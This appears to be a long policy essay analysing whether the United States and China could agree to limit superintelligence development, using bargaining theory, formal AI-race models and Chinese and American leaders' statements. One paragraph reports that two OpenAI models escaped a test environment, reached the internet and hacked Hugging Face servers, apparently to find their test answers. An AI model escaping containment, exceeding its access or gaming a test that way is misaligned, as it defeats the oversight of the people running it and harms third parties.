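War is costly, so there should always be some settlement that both sides would prefer to a war with the same outcome. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) found two convincing reasons why rational governments might still fail to reach one. An AI race is also costly and dangerous for both sides, so his reasoning applies to it too.

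One reason a deal could fail is private information. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put his own side's chances at about half, so the two estimates added up to more than 100%. Japan knew more about both armies, but the Russians had no reason to believe its boasts, and Japan would have ruined its plans by revealing them. AI laboratories also keep their best models and methods secret. If China privately puts p, its chance of winning the race, at 0.5 while Washington puts it at 0.2, American negotiators may offer terms that they consider generous but China refuses.

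The other reason is the commitment problem, in which a bargain that both sides prefer fails because one of them cannot credibly promise to keep it later. In Fearon's main example, one state is growing stronger. Suppose two states dispute something that yields 1 a year, and each values next year's yield at 0.9 of this year's, so keeping all of it permanently is worth 10. The declining state would lose 2 by fighting, whether or not it won. The rising state has a 30% chance of winning a war today and a 70% chance from next year. Fighting now is therefore worth 0.7 × 10 − 2 = 5 to the declining state. If it waits, the rising state can offer it at most all of this year's yield. From next year the rising state will be strong enough to demand nine-tenths of each year's yield, whatever it has promised, so waiting is worth at most 1.9 and the declining state attacks now.

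Neither state in this example is mistaken about the other, and neither is especially greedy. The declining state does not even expect an attack. It fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger. In general, Fearon shows that attacking is rational when

δp₂ − p₁ > c(1 − δ)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, δ is the weight that each state gives to the next period, and *c* is the declining state's cost of war.

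If America were about to build superintelligence, it would be the rising state. It could promise to share the benefits and leave China alone, but nobody could hold it to that promise once it had a decisive advantage. China would therefore have a strong reason to stop the American programme beforehand, by treaty or by force. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies Fearon's two reasons to AI and argues that both, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war. A halt would remove the commitment problem, because neither country would become too powerful to be held to its promises.

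A parity deal reverses the problem, because China becomes the rising state. China may sincerely promise to keep respecting the limits once it has caught up, but it will then have less reason to keep that promise, and Washington knows this in advance. Fearon describes a similar case from 1939, when Stalin demanded some small Finnish islands that he thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the two countries fought a war that neither wanted. Chips and research secrets are like the islands because whoever receives them has a stronger position in the next round of bargaining.

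Unlike the islands, chips and research can be handed over a little at a time. This helps because, as Fearon notes, a transfer makes war rational only if even the smallest possible piece would change the balance sharply. The United States could stop the transfers if China broke its word. That would work if AI power grew steadily with the number of chips, but not if some last small step led to a runaway improvement.

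A third possible obstacle to a bargain is a prize that can't be divided, but this doesn't seem to be a separate problem for superintelligence. Two countries could agree to share the income from a superintelligent system, or the decisions about its use. The difficulty is that the country holding it could stop sharing whenever it liked. Fearon thought indivisible prizes were rare, since states can usually make side payments, take turns or even draw lots. Robert Powell's 2006 article went further and denied that indivisibility was a separate cause of war at all, according to Wikisum's *War as a Commitment Problem*, an anonymous set of reading notes.

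Breakout creates a commitment problem even between equals. Fearon compares it to the position of two gunslingers who would each rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings normally encourage cooperation, because each side can punish the other's cheating next time. That fails here, since the victim may not survive to punish anyone. If p_f is a state's chance of winning when it strikes first, p_s its chance when it strikes second, and c_A and c_B the two sides' costs of fighting as shares of the prize, a stable bargain exists only if

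p_f − p_s < c_A + c_B

Suppose that a country had a 70% chance of winning the AI race if it broke out first, and a 30% chance if its rival did. A deal could then hold only if the two countries' combined losses from racing exceeded 40% of the prize's value. Those losses include the expected loss from a catastrophe, so a deal is easier to keep when both governments take the danger seriously. Verification helps by reducing the advantage of moving first.

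Fearon doubted that the temptation to strike first had often caused wars by itself. In July 1914 European leaders believed strongly in the advantage of attacking first, yet they had lived in peace for years with the same weapons. He thought the temptation mainly leaves less room for compromise and makes other disputes more dangerous.

### When the rival gains more

A state may also refuse a beneficial bargain because its rival would benefit more. Political scientists call this a concern for relative gains. In the payoff model with p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, racing is worth 14 to China and a frozen lead is worth 22, a gain of 8. Suppose the same deal is worth 40 more to the United States than racing, because the United States keeps its lead and avoids the danger. If China counts each point of American gain as a quarter-point loss to itself, the deal leaves it 2 points worse off than racing, and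 it refuses.

A government should worry more about its rival's gains when the rival could use them against it. China would be only irritated if America grew richer but could not use the wealth against it, whereas it would be threatened if America could turn the gains into military superiority. China would then also face a commitment problem, because America could not credibly promise not to use that superiority. Relative gains therefore matter most for a deal that freezes America's lead in chips, since America could use that lead against China.

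They could equally make China want parity more. A government that cared about its relative position would see the end of America's lead as a benefit even if its own AI programme gained nothing.

### Closeness and danger

The payoff model treats the chance of catastrophe as fixed, but that chance may well rise as China catches up. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows why in one of the first formal models of an AI race. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Enmity, *e*, measures how much each team dislikes losing, and can represent hostility between states. It ranges from 0, where a team does not care who wins, to 1, where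 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

If everyone knows everyone's capability, the leader takes just enough risk to stay ahead. Its safety level is

s = Δ/e

up to a maximum of 1, where Δ is its lead over the second team. A leader that is far ahead can afford every precaution, while one with a rival at its heels takes almost none. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the overall chance of disaster is 67%. Halving the enmity reduces it to 42%.

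Catching up would therefore raise China's estimates of both p, which favours racing, and r, which favours a deal. If r passed 38% in an even race, China would accept parity after all. This assumes that Chinese leaders see that a closer race is more dangerous, and that skipping precautions saves time. The teams in the model also cannot stop or negotiate, so it shows how bad a race could get but not whether anyone would agree to end it.

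In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that can stop advancing, though they think the results might also apply to the United States and China. At every moment, each company chooses how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed. Safety research advances at a steady rate *g*, slower than full speed. When the more capable company gets ahead of safety research, both companies risk a disaster that would end all profits. A company's profits grow with its own capability at a rate α and shrink with its rival's at a lower rate β.

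If the risk is low, both companies race. If it is high, both hold back at the pace of safety research, without a treaty or a government to make them. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each expects of the other. Starting level with each other and with safety research, the two do better by holding back together than by racing together when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)

where λ is the effective rate of disaster in a race. The right-hand side is the extra growth in profits from going at full speed.

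While one company is behind, it races until it draws level. The leader goes some distance beyond what is safe, then waits for either safety research or its rival to catch up. In effect, this is a self-enforcing parity deal. China would give up nothing until it had caught up, while the United States would have to wait as its lead disappeared. The companies can accept this because both earn more when they advance equally. A government that expected the winner to dominate the world would find it much harder to accept.

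The two models give opposite results on secrecy. Armstrong and colleagues found that teams take more risks when they know how capable everyone is. With two teams, μ = 1 and full enmity, the chance of disaster is 50% if nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, and 67% if everyone's capability is known. Fudenberg and Koh found that restraint is harder to sustain when capabilities are hidden, because a company that secretly speeds up can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. The results differ because the teams in Armstrong's model can't leave the race, so knowing that a rival is close only makes them more reckless. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can hold back, and seeing each other's capabilities lets them respond to cheating. China's reluctance to reveal its capabilities might therefore make sense before a deal, but it would be a serious obstacle once a deal was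 in place.

### Would the weaker side cheat?

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that neither country should want to cheat. It shares the assumptions behind American calls to race, which are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. On those assumptions, it argues, a race is likely to be disastrous even for the country ahead. Its rival might attack before the project was complete. The sudden leap in ability needed for a decisive advantage would also make the system hard to control, and the few people in charge of it could seize power at home.

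They conclude that the race is a trust dilemma and not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by cheating whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers to cooperate if the other will, and cheats only because it fears being cheated. Their example gives each country 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. The remaining payoffs, as their text describes the game, are 2 for a country that races alone and 0 for the one it leaves behind, although their printed table has these two the wrong way round. A country that thinks its rival will hold back with probability *q* should then hold back too if

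10q > 2q + (1 − q)

that is, if q is above 11%. Inspections would not have to be anywhere near perfect to give that much confidence.

This low figure depends on both countries gaining equally from restraint. If a frozen lead were worth only 3 to China instead of 10, the same calculation would require China to be more than 50% sure of American restraint. Katzke and Futerman warn of war, but they also admit that a rival that thought it was likely enough to win might prefer to keep racing rather than attack, though only if the race were dangerously close. China would fit that description if it expected to catch up.

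The conclusion is different when the players are unequal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a Frontrunner and a Laggard, each of which either races or pauses. In the model, a country that wins by racing causes a catastrophe 15% of the time, while a country that pauses is safe but slower. Both prefer a joint pause to a joint race, because each country's chance of winning is the same either way and only the race is dangerous. The question is whether either would gain by racing while the other paused.

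The Laggard would gain far more than the Frontrunner from racing while the other side pauses. Suppose the winner takes everything and the Frontrunner would win 73% of the time if both raced or both paused. At the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues examine, their formulas imply that racing alone raises the Frontrunner's chance of winning from 73% to 92%, and the Laggard's from 27% to 62%. The Frontrunner therefore keeps to a joint pause if it thinks a catastrophe would be at least 0.4 times as bad as winning would be good. The Laggard needs to think it would be at least 2.8 times as bad.

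If the Frontrunner's lead is so large that it would win 95% of the time, it pauses even if the Laggard races. The Laggard still races unless it thinks a catastrophe would be almost four times as bad as winning would be good. Roussel and colleagues call this situation Subversion. American opponents of a pause fear this outcome, in which a careful United States holds back and China uses the opportunity to overtake it.

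This result is compatible with the falling-behind argument because the two concern different deals and different decisions. A pause in the model preserves the Frontrunner's chance of winning, so it resembles a frozen lead, which also did badly in the payoff model. The model also has no inspectors, so a player that cheats runs no risk of being caught. The result suggests that a weaker country may have good reason to sign a deal and then cheat, which makes verification more important for getting China to comply than for getting it to sign.

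Roussel and colleagues think a stable pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly fear losing control of AI. They cite open letters, American opinion polls, and new government institutes and summits, mostly in the West. This evidence does not show whether decision-makers in Beijing fear this more than before.

### How long a deal could last

Even a deal that both countries want may become harder to keep over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower six months behind. At first, the follower gets about 81% of its progress by learning from the leader and the rest from its own research. If only the leader stopped, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because it has less to learn from the leader as the gap closes.

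During a joint pause, neither country's models improve, but both countries keep adding chips, so a secret programme moves faster the later it starts. The follower would need 12 months to overtake the leader if it cheated on the first day, 8.6 months if it cheated after a year, and 5.7 months if it cheated after two years. The leader would therefore have less time to respond as the pause went on, even though the visible gap between the two countries' models stayed the same.

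Inspections have to become more intensive to make up for this, and each country will pay for them only up to what it gains from the deal. The deal can hold if

ξ/w ≤ G/η

where *w* is the time available to respond, ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat, *G* is the gain from cooperating compared with racing, and η is the cost of inspections. When the countries differ, the stricter requirement and the smaller willingness to pay decide the matter. In Gan's main example the response time must be at least 6.9 months, and the deal can hold until about month 19. Halving the cost of inspections extends this to almost month 32, and doubling it prevents a deal from the start. The inspectors need not be very good. At the beginning, a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time is enough to make cheating unprofitable. A government that wanted real safety would still worry, since an attempt made anyway would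 succeed 68% of the time.

These dates are illustrative, like the payoffs above, because Gan chose the values that the two countries put on survival and control. The direction of the results is more informative, and much of it weakens the argument that weakness makes China a willing partner. If China would have 45% of the control after a contested race instead of 50%, the last date falls from month 19 to month 11, and at 40% it falls to month 3. The pause preserves each country's expected share of control, as in the model of Roussel and colleagues, so a weaker follower gains less from keeping the deal and more from a successful breakout.

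Parity creates a different problem, because if both countries have equally good models, whoever cheats is ahead at once. Gan finds that a deal between equals can hold only if a small lead is not decisive. If a lead equal to six months' progress at full speed were decisive, no deal would work at the baseline cost of inspections. If a decisive lead took 12 months' progress, the deal could hold for about a year. The terms most likely to persuade China to sign may therefore be the hardest to enforce.

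Greater danger does not always help a deal hold. A deal depends partly on each country's threat to start racing again if it catches the other cheating. In one scenario, racing from the start of the pause brings an 80% chance of catastrophe, so the leading country would rather keep waiting than carry out its threat, and the threat does not deter cheating. After six months of safety research, the risk has fallen enough to make the threat believable, and the deal can hold from then until about month 10. If unrestrained development carries only a 25% chance of catastrophe, the threat is believable from the first day, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the deal fails almost immediately.

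Gan suggests that the two countries could prolong a deal by doing equal amounts of safety research under inspection. That makes cooperation more valuable and cheating less tempting, and in one example it moves the last date from month 19 to between months 25 and 26. Stopping the growth in chips would prolong the deal further, because the follower's catch-up time would no longer shrink. But it would also lock in China's large disadvantage in compute for as long as the deal lasted.

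## What Chinese leaders and state media have said about AI risk and slowing down

Chinese leaders' public statements are the most direct evidence of how they see their chances in the AI race and its dangers. The tone of some statements has grown more alarmed since 2023, but none of the officials quoted below has called for a halt. When American executives proposed a slowdown in September 2026, Chinese officials and state media reacted with suspicion.

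### How much authority a statement has

Speeches by Xi Jinping have the most authority, because other officials and editors take their wording from them. *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (Xi, 2026), delivered at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July, set out China's position. Four months later, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance"; Qing Yuan, 2026) called the speech a fundamental guide and repeated whole sentences from it. Several Chinese texts that contain the same line about human control are therefore closer to one piece of evidence than to several.

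Qing Yuan's article appeared in *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth"), the Communist Party's theory journal. Articles there show what the Party's editors think officials should read, though the leadership may not have decided anything. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson speaks for the government, but is answering the day's questions and talking largely to foreigners.

*People's Daily* is the Party's own newspaper, while the *Global Times*, which belongs to the same group, is a nationalist tabloid that often makes its points by quoting sympathetic experts. Scientists speak only for themselves, even in the state press. In *China Daily*'s *Superintelligence development: Better slow than sorry*, an interviewee worried that superintelligence might turn out "super-malevolent", and the editors added that the views "don't necessarily represent those of China Daily".

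In January 2026 *People's Daily*, the Party's newspaper, printed Peng and Zeng (2026), *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching superintelligence"), a dialogue between one of its commentators and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng had signed a 2023 open letter that called for a pause in giant AI experiments. The newspaper's editors evidently considered him a respectable guide to the subject, but printing his views did not commit the government to them.

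### Warnings about losing control

Xi told the Shanghai conference that the world must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control" and "ensure that AI is always under human control". He proposed laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, and wanted countries to agree on a global framework "at an early date". A treaty on superintelligence would need most of these measures, but a country that meant to keep developing AI as fast as it safely could would need them too.

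The rest of the speech fits the second aim better. Xi's first point was about innovation, and he called AI a "rare, historic opportunity". He wanted "this fine steed of AI" to gallop "with both speed and stability". Right after the passage on human control, he urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" and placing one country's security above others'. This is Beijing's standard complaint about American technology restrictions. So a Chinese negotiator could cite the same paragraph in favour of monitoring AI and against any deal that kept China behind.

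Other senior officials had spoken earlier. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page memo, quotes three of them:

- Zhang Jun, China's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council in July 2023 that AI must not become a "runaway wild horse". He wanted people to keep "the ability to press the stop button at critical moments".
- Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang warned the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025 that "reckless competition among countries" would produce a "gray rhino", an obvious and serious danger that people ignore.
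- Premier Li Qiang told the World AI Conference in July 2025 that countries should form a global governance framework with broad consensus "as soon as possible".

Zhang's wording came closest to a call for a halt, but he was asking that people remain able to stop AI in an emergency, not that they stop it beforehand. Ding blamed competition between countries as well as careless use of the technology, so he came closest to rejecting the race itself. He wanted UN-centred talks to produce "robust rules" but did not say what the rules should forbid.

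Beijing also worries about dangers that have little to do with superintelligence. On 13 September 2026, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI's six principal risks, including one to the security of China's political regime (Rao, 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*). The columnist Catherine Thorbecke thinks Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart (*AI Armageddon looks different from China*, The Straits Times, 2026).

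Chen's concern for the regime may or may not give China a reason to sign a treaty. Censorship and domestic regulation can address much of that concern, which leaves little reason to sign. But a party that tolerates no rival centre of power has an unusually strong reason to fear a machine that nobody can control.

### The "intelligence explosion" article

Qing Yuan's article, which *Qiushi* published on 16 November 2026, has the most alarming language. It first warns of deepfakes, automated attacks on cities' water and electricity systems, and autonomous weapons, then turns to what Qing Yuan considers more worrying. The article says that frontier models already show signs of escaping human restraint, that AI could develop goals that differ from what people expect during an intelligence explosion (*zhineng baofa*, 智能爆发), and that there might even be major risks to human survival.

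Readers disagree about how to translate *zhineng baofa*. Most English accounts would translate it as "intelligence explosion", the established term for a runaway process in which AI builds better AI at an increasing rate. This is the route to superintelligence that MIRI and the AI Futures Project fear. But according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), some Chinese readers take it as a looser "intelligence burst". That might mean only that AI is improving quickly.

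The rest of the article somewhat supports the stronger reading. Qing Yuan writes that advanced AI agents already show signs of continually evolving on their own, and that it is hard to predict from existing tests how capable they will become. The article's warning about human survival does not depend on the translation.

According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, calls the article's language on existential risk the strongest in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. jacquesthibs adds that some may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the article doesn't call for slowing down.

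The article's practical proposals are cautious. Qing Yuan wants countries to draw red lines that nobody may cross, which sounds like support for binding limits, but doesn't propose where to draw them. Qing Yuan also asks governments to leave industry reasonable room to experiment and to respect each country's right to regulate AI in its own way. Because mistrust has stalled work on military AI and joint risk assessment, Qing Yuan suggests starting with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief. Cooperation on these might build trust, but it would be a slow way to reach a deal if superintelligence is only a few years away.

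Five months earlier, a magazine on *Qiushi*'s website had carried a much calmer view. Yang Jianlei (2026), in *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* ("The stronger AI becomes, what do we need more?"), described AI as a tool without consciousness or moral responsibility. Yang dismissed the panic about machines replacing people as a misunderstanding that could lead to strategic mistakes, and argued that China's key task was to go from follower to leader in AI. The magazine presented the essay as one of three scholars' views for reference, so the contrast with November doesn't prove that the Party changed its mind.

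In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They were apparently looking for the answers to their test. This may have made the danger easier to take seriously. Zhong Yan (2026) discussed the incident on *Qiushi*'s website in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* ("Who should take the blame if AI gets out of control?"), writing that more and more people regard loss of control as a real risk rather than science fiction.

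Zhong wanted governments to regulate AI faster and leading companies to proceed prudently, but opposed refusing to develop it. Zhong faulted the European Union for regulation so strict that it hinders innovation, and the United States for leaving safety to the market, citing the OpenAI incident as proof. The Party commentator used the incident to argue for China's existing policy and criticise America's, rather than treating it as the "warning shot" that supporters of a pause hope for.

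### Suspicion of the American slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published a letter asking the United States and China to agree on a "speed limit" for AI. Two days later, a journalist asked China's Foreign Ministry about the American debate. According to *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global AI governance, and that all parties should promote "open and inclusive" development.

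In his reported response, Guo criticised the tone and motives of the debate. He did not rule out limits on AI or offer any. Rao and *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026) both reported the response as a rejection of American calls to slow down, a natural interpretation that goes further than his reported words.

Qi's own article, published in the *Global Times* on 16 September, argued that Amodei and American officials shared the aim of containing China, even though Amodei wanted to slow down and the officials refused to. Ma Jihua, a telecoms expert, told the newspaper that a front-runner who finds it harder to stay ahead naturally wants everyone else to slow down. Ma also predicted that no American company would really slow down: "They all want others to slow down while they keep running."

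State media had raised a similar objection before Amodei's letter. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) reports that Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, warned that safety talks could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Thorbecke concludes that Beijing already takes the risks seriously, and that the difficult part is persuading its officials that AI safety is not just a way to hold China back.

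Amodei's proposal gave them good reason to think it was. The News International's *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (2026) points out that he wanted to keep "democracies' AI lead over autocracies as large as possible" and to tighten controls on chips. Chinese hostility to his letter is therefore good evidence that Beijing would refuse a deal that locked in the US lead, but much weaker evidence about how it would respond to a deal based on parity, which nobody had offered.

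Some of the *Global Times*' reasoning would also weigh against accepting parity. If American companies would never really slow down, any deal is likely to break. Qi also cited Stanford's low estimate of the American lead, and if China expects an even race, it has less reason to accept parity. But Chinese leaders may not believe either claim. A nationalist newspaper has reason to report that China is catching up whether or not officials privately agree.

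Yu Yongjie's *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* ("Those most to be feared are the people holding the 'deadly weapon'") (2026), published in the *Beijing Youth Daily*, makes a different case against stopping. Yu accepts that nobody can be certain whether AI will do evil. But he traces the West's "doomsday" anxiety to societies in which rich companies control the technology and influence the government. In China, he says, a strong state will correct anything that threatens society's basic welfare. He argues that anxiety will not stop technology, so the real task is to govern it well.

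A newspaper column has little authority, but the argument matters if China's leaders share it. They would then see domestic regulation as a substitute for a treaty, at least for Chinese AI. They would still worry about American AI because they could not regulate it, and Zhong had already blamed American laxity for the OpenAI incident. They would therefore have a reason to want treaty limits on American laboratories but would think such limits unnecessary for Chinese ones.

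China criticized the slowdown, but the two presidents still agreed to the SI Dialogue later in September. Chinese policymakers had "been preparing for some of the same risks" that worried Anthropic's researchers, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

### Calls for global governance

Chinese officials usually ask for global rules under the United Nations. The Foreign Ministry's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which MIRI quotes, supported UN discussions on an international institution to govern AI. A serious treaty on superintelligence would need such a body to set limits and inspect data centres. Supporters of a deal can reasonably take this as a sign that China accepts international authority over AI in principle.

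The institutions that China has built or promised would spread AI rather than slow it down. In Shanghai, Xi announced that the new World AI Cooperation Organization had been founded there. He promised developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, application centres with six regional and international groupings, and an AI weather-warning system for 30 countries. Much of this would spread Chinese AI. The day before the speech, CCTV asked the Foreign Ministry about claims that China was using the conference to win support in the Global South and dominance over its rivals (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, 2026).

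Xi went further at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies on 12 and 13 September, where he proposed an initiative on open-source AI and offered to set up a shared BRICS developer community, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026). During that summit, Amodei published his letter asking for a limit on the pace of AI development. To accept Plan A's probable ban on new open-weight models, Xi would have to withdraw part of a public offer to other governments.

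Beijing's public position is also hard to reconcile with a deal run by two countries. In June, spokesperson Mao Ning told reporters that AI is not "the exclusive domain of major countries", according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). MIRI's draft would begin with an Executive Council of only two major countries. China could avoid this conflict by negotiating with Washington first and then asking the UN to endorse the result. If it insisted that the UN negotiate the limits from the start, the limits might come too late. Qing Yuan complains that governments often take years to agree on a single technical standard.

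The demand for equal access to technology is similarly ambiguous. Qing Yuan cites World Bank figures showing that a few developed countries have 87% of large AI models and 91% of AI venture capital, and blames repeated export controls for eroding trust between the major powers. Beijing may simply want the chips, or it may be setting access to them as a condition for its cooperation.

An American offer could help distinguish the two motives. Suppose Washington proposed the same cap on AI training for both countries, set low enough that China could reach it without more chips. The Chinese government should be interested if it wants safety and equal status, but if it wants chips, it would reply that the United States must lift its export controls first.

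### What MIRI's memo leaves out

MIRI's July 2026 memo collects quotations to show that China's government and prominent figures want "to coordinate on the problem of AI". The quotations support that claim, and MIRI does not say that Beijing has endorsed a halt. But MIRI campaigns for a halt and chose the quotations with that goal in mind.

The memo quotes Xi as saying that because AI is advancing so fast, "we must […] constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". The ellipsis joins two separate sentences. In the speech, Xi says AI's speed first requires that its development be "for the positive, for good and for humanity", then calls for "precise and effective" oversight, and ends the list with the warning about loss of control. The memo also quotes his call for human control at length but stops just before the sentence on national security, and it omits his praise for AI's historic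 opportunity. Its readers would not learn that Xi attached conditions to cooperation or that he wanted faster innovation.

It also puts officials and scholars in one list. Seven of the 12 entries concern government statements or agreements, and the other five come from a safety institute and from scholars. Those five contain every explicit mention of extinction or existential risk and the only support for a pause, which is Zeng's signature on the 2023 letter.

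The memo was written before Guo's remarks and the *Global Times* article. It also doesn't include the *Qiushi* article, which would have been its best evidence because a Party journal was using language about human survival that MIRI had previously found only among scholars.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

Most of these statements are cheap talk, meaning that they cost the speaker nothing. Every government can say that people should control AI, whether or not it would accept limits. A statement is informative only if a government that wanted a deal would be more likely to make it than one that didn't. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much more:

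P(willing | statement) = wA / [wA + (1 − w)B]

Here *w* is the probability that China is willing to accept a deal, as estimated before the statement. *A* is the probability that a willing government would make the statement, and *B* is the probability that an unwilling one would.

Suppose *w* is 20%. If 95% of willing governments and 90% of unwilling ones would call for human control of AI, hearing such a call raises the estimate only to 21%. Hostile statements can also be weak evidence. An unwilling government would call an American slowdown a plot, but a willing one might do the same to get better terms. If 95% of unwilling governments and 80% of willing ones would say this, hearing it lowers the estimate only to 17%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why neither MIRI's list nor a list of angry *Global Times* articles should change anyone's mind very much.

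A costly signal is an action that a government would be reluctant to take unless it meant what it said. Suppose the estimated chance that a government is willing to accept a deal is 20%. If 40% of willing governments but only 5% of unwilling ones would take some action, seeing the government take it raises the estimate to 67%.

A statement is better evidence of concern when making it could cause problems for the government. Zhang and Ding were speaking to foreign audiences, who like to hear that China is responsible. Qing Yuan was writing in Chinese for Party officials, some of whom have to promote AI in their provinces and ministries. Telling them that AI might threaten human survival could make that work harder, so the *Qiushi* article probably deserves more weight than another speech at Davos.

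In September China published the third edition of its AI safety governance framework, which covers autonomous agents, cyber threats from frontier models, and recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself. The researcher Gabriel Wagner sees "more common ground than people might assume" between Amodei's concerns and the Chinese government's, The News International reports. The framework is a more useful sign than a speech because regulators might act on it, but it commits China to little until regulators make a company do something expensive.

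China's leaders have had opportunities to signal that they take AI risk seriously. Only five of the country's ten leading developers published safety test results with any of their models over a year, according to Concordia AI research that Thorbecke cites. Requiring all ten to do so would be a modest signal. A stronger one would be to restrain Zhipu (also known as Z.ai), which wants its next model to be "fully self-training", as jacquesthibs notes. That would slow China's progress in the kind of research that a deal on superintelligence would have to limit.

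Beijing may have other motives even for an action that requires sacrifice. It might restrain a company to protect the Party's control at home, or end open-weight releases because Chinese companies wanted to charge for their models. Inviting American inspectors into a Chinese data centre would be harder to explain by such motives, because it would expose secrets without strengthening the Party's control.

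China has had little reason so far to make sacrifices that would signal interest in a deal. *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* reports that Trump told an audience in September that Amodei's letter "won't stop our progress", and called the fear of AI taking over a "hoax". Even a Chinese government that wanted a deal would have been foolish to slow its own laboratories while the American president was promising not to slow his. The absence of such sacrifices is therefore weaker evidence of unwillingness than it would be if Washington had made a serious offer.

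## What leaders have said about ruling the world

In weighing a deal, China and the United States would each have to guess what the other would do with superintelligence if it built it first. People who argue about a deal often quote leaders who have linked AI to ruling or dominating the world, but they draw opposite conclusions. China's leaders would refuse a deal, or sign it and cheat, if they want to conquer the world, but a deal would protect them if they are afraid of American conquest.

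### Putin's lesson for schoolchildren

The best-known statement came from Russian President Vladimir Putin, not from an American or Chinese leader. On 1 September 2017, he told students that the leader in AI "will be the ruler of the world", as AP's *Putin* (2017) reported. He was giving an "open lesson" for the first day of the Russian school year, which more than a million schoolchildren were expected to watch online, according to the Kremlin's *National open lesson Russia Focused on the Future* (2017). In his opening remarks, he urged them to do better than Russia's competitors and warned that some countries had larger populations and more advanced technology.

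In context, Putin's remark that whoever leads in AI will rule the world sounds more like a warning than the statement of ambition it is often quoted as. He added that it would be "strongly undesirable" for anyone to win a monopoly and promised that Russia would share its know-how. *Vladimir Putin Says Whoever Leads in Artificial Intelligence Will Rule the World* (Meyer, 2017) also quotes him on AI's "threats that are difficult to predict". In May 2019 he said again that anyone with a monopoly in AI would rule the world, according to the Russian state news agency TASS. At a later conference in Moscow, he warned against letting the West develop such a monopoly and promised a more ambitious Russian strategy, according to GZERO Media's *Putin takes aim at West's "AI monopoly"*.

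Russia was well behind in AI, so Putin's remarks show how the leader of a weaker power may react to believing that leadership in AI determines who rules. He objected to anyone else having a monopoly and told his own country to try harder. The quotation does not show whether a government in that position would want a treaty or want to race, and it is not evidence of what Xi Jinping thinks.

### Trump on winning and dominating

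Donald Trump has made similar remarks many times. In early July 2026 he told CNBC that "whoever's number one is going to really win the race", according to IANS's *Trump says US must win AI race* (2026). On 23 July he told an audience of state governors, power companies and others at the Environmental Protection Agency that America's goal "must be to dominate the future" and that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win, period". Greminger (2026), in *America and China can be allies against AI catastrophe*, described this as part of a "salvo of hostile rhetoric".

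The full speech, in Senate Democrats' *TRANSCRIPT* (2026), is mostly about electricity bills. Trump praised technology companies for agreeing to pay for their own power plants. He boasted that the United States led China in AI "and just about every other category, including crypto". He said a country that came second in AI would be "second overall" because the business is so large, and gave Georgia's revenue from data centres as an example. He never said what the winner would do to the loser. He also expressed "a lot of respect" for Xi, who was due to visit in September. Domination in this speech seems to mean being the richest and strongest country.

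In another passage, which may matter more for a deal, Trump said that "other nations are trying to get us to slow down" by spending money on propaganda, and he accused China of lobbying American communities to reject data centres. He suspects a Chinese plot behind some American calls to slow down, much as the *Global Times* suspects an American plot behind Amodei's letter.

By September Trump was also talking about AI's dangers. He said on 13 September that winning would help to address them, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Nine days later he told the United Nations General Assembly that "whoever wins SI, whoever wins Superintelligence wins". The headline of Innocent (2026), *Whoever wins AI race will dominate the world*, makes a stronger claim than the quotation. Trump announced the new official name for AI in the same speech, so by "Superintelligence"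 he probably meant AI in general.

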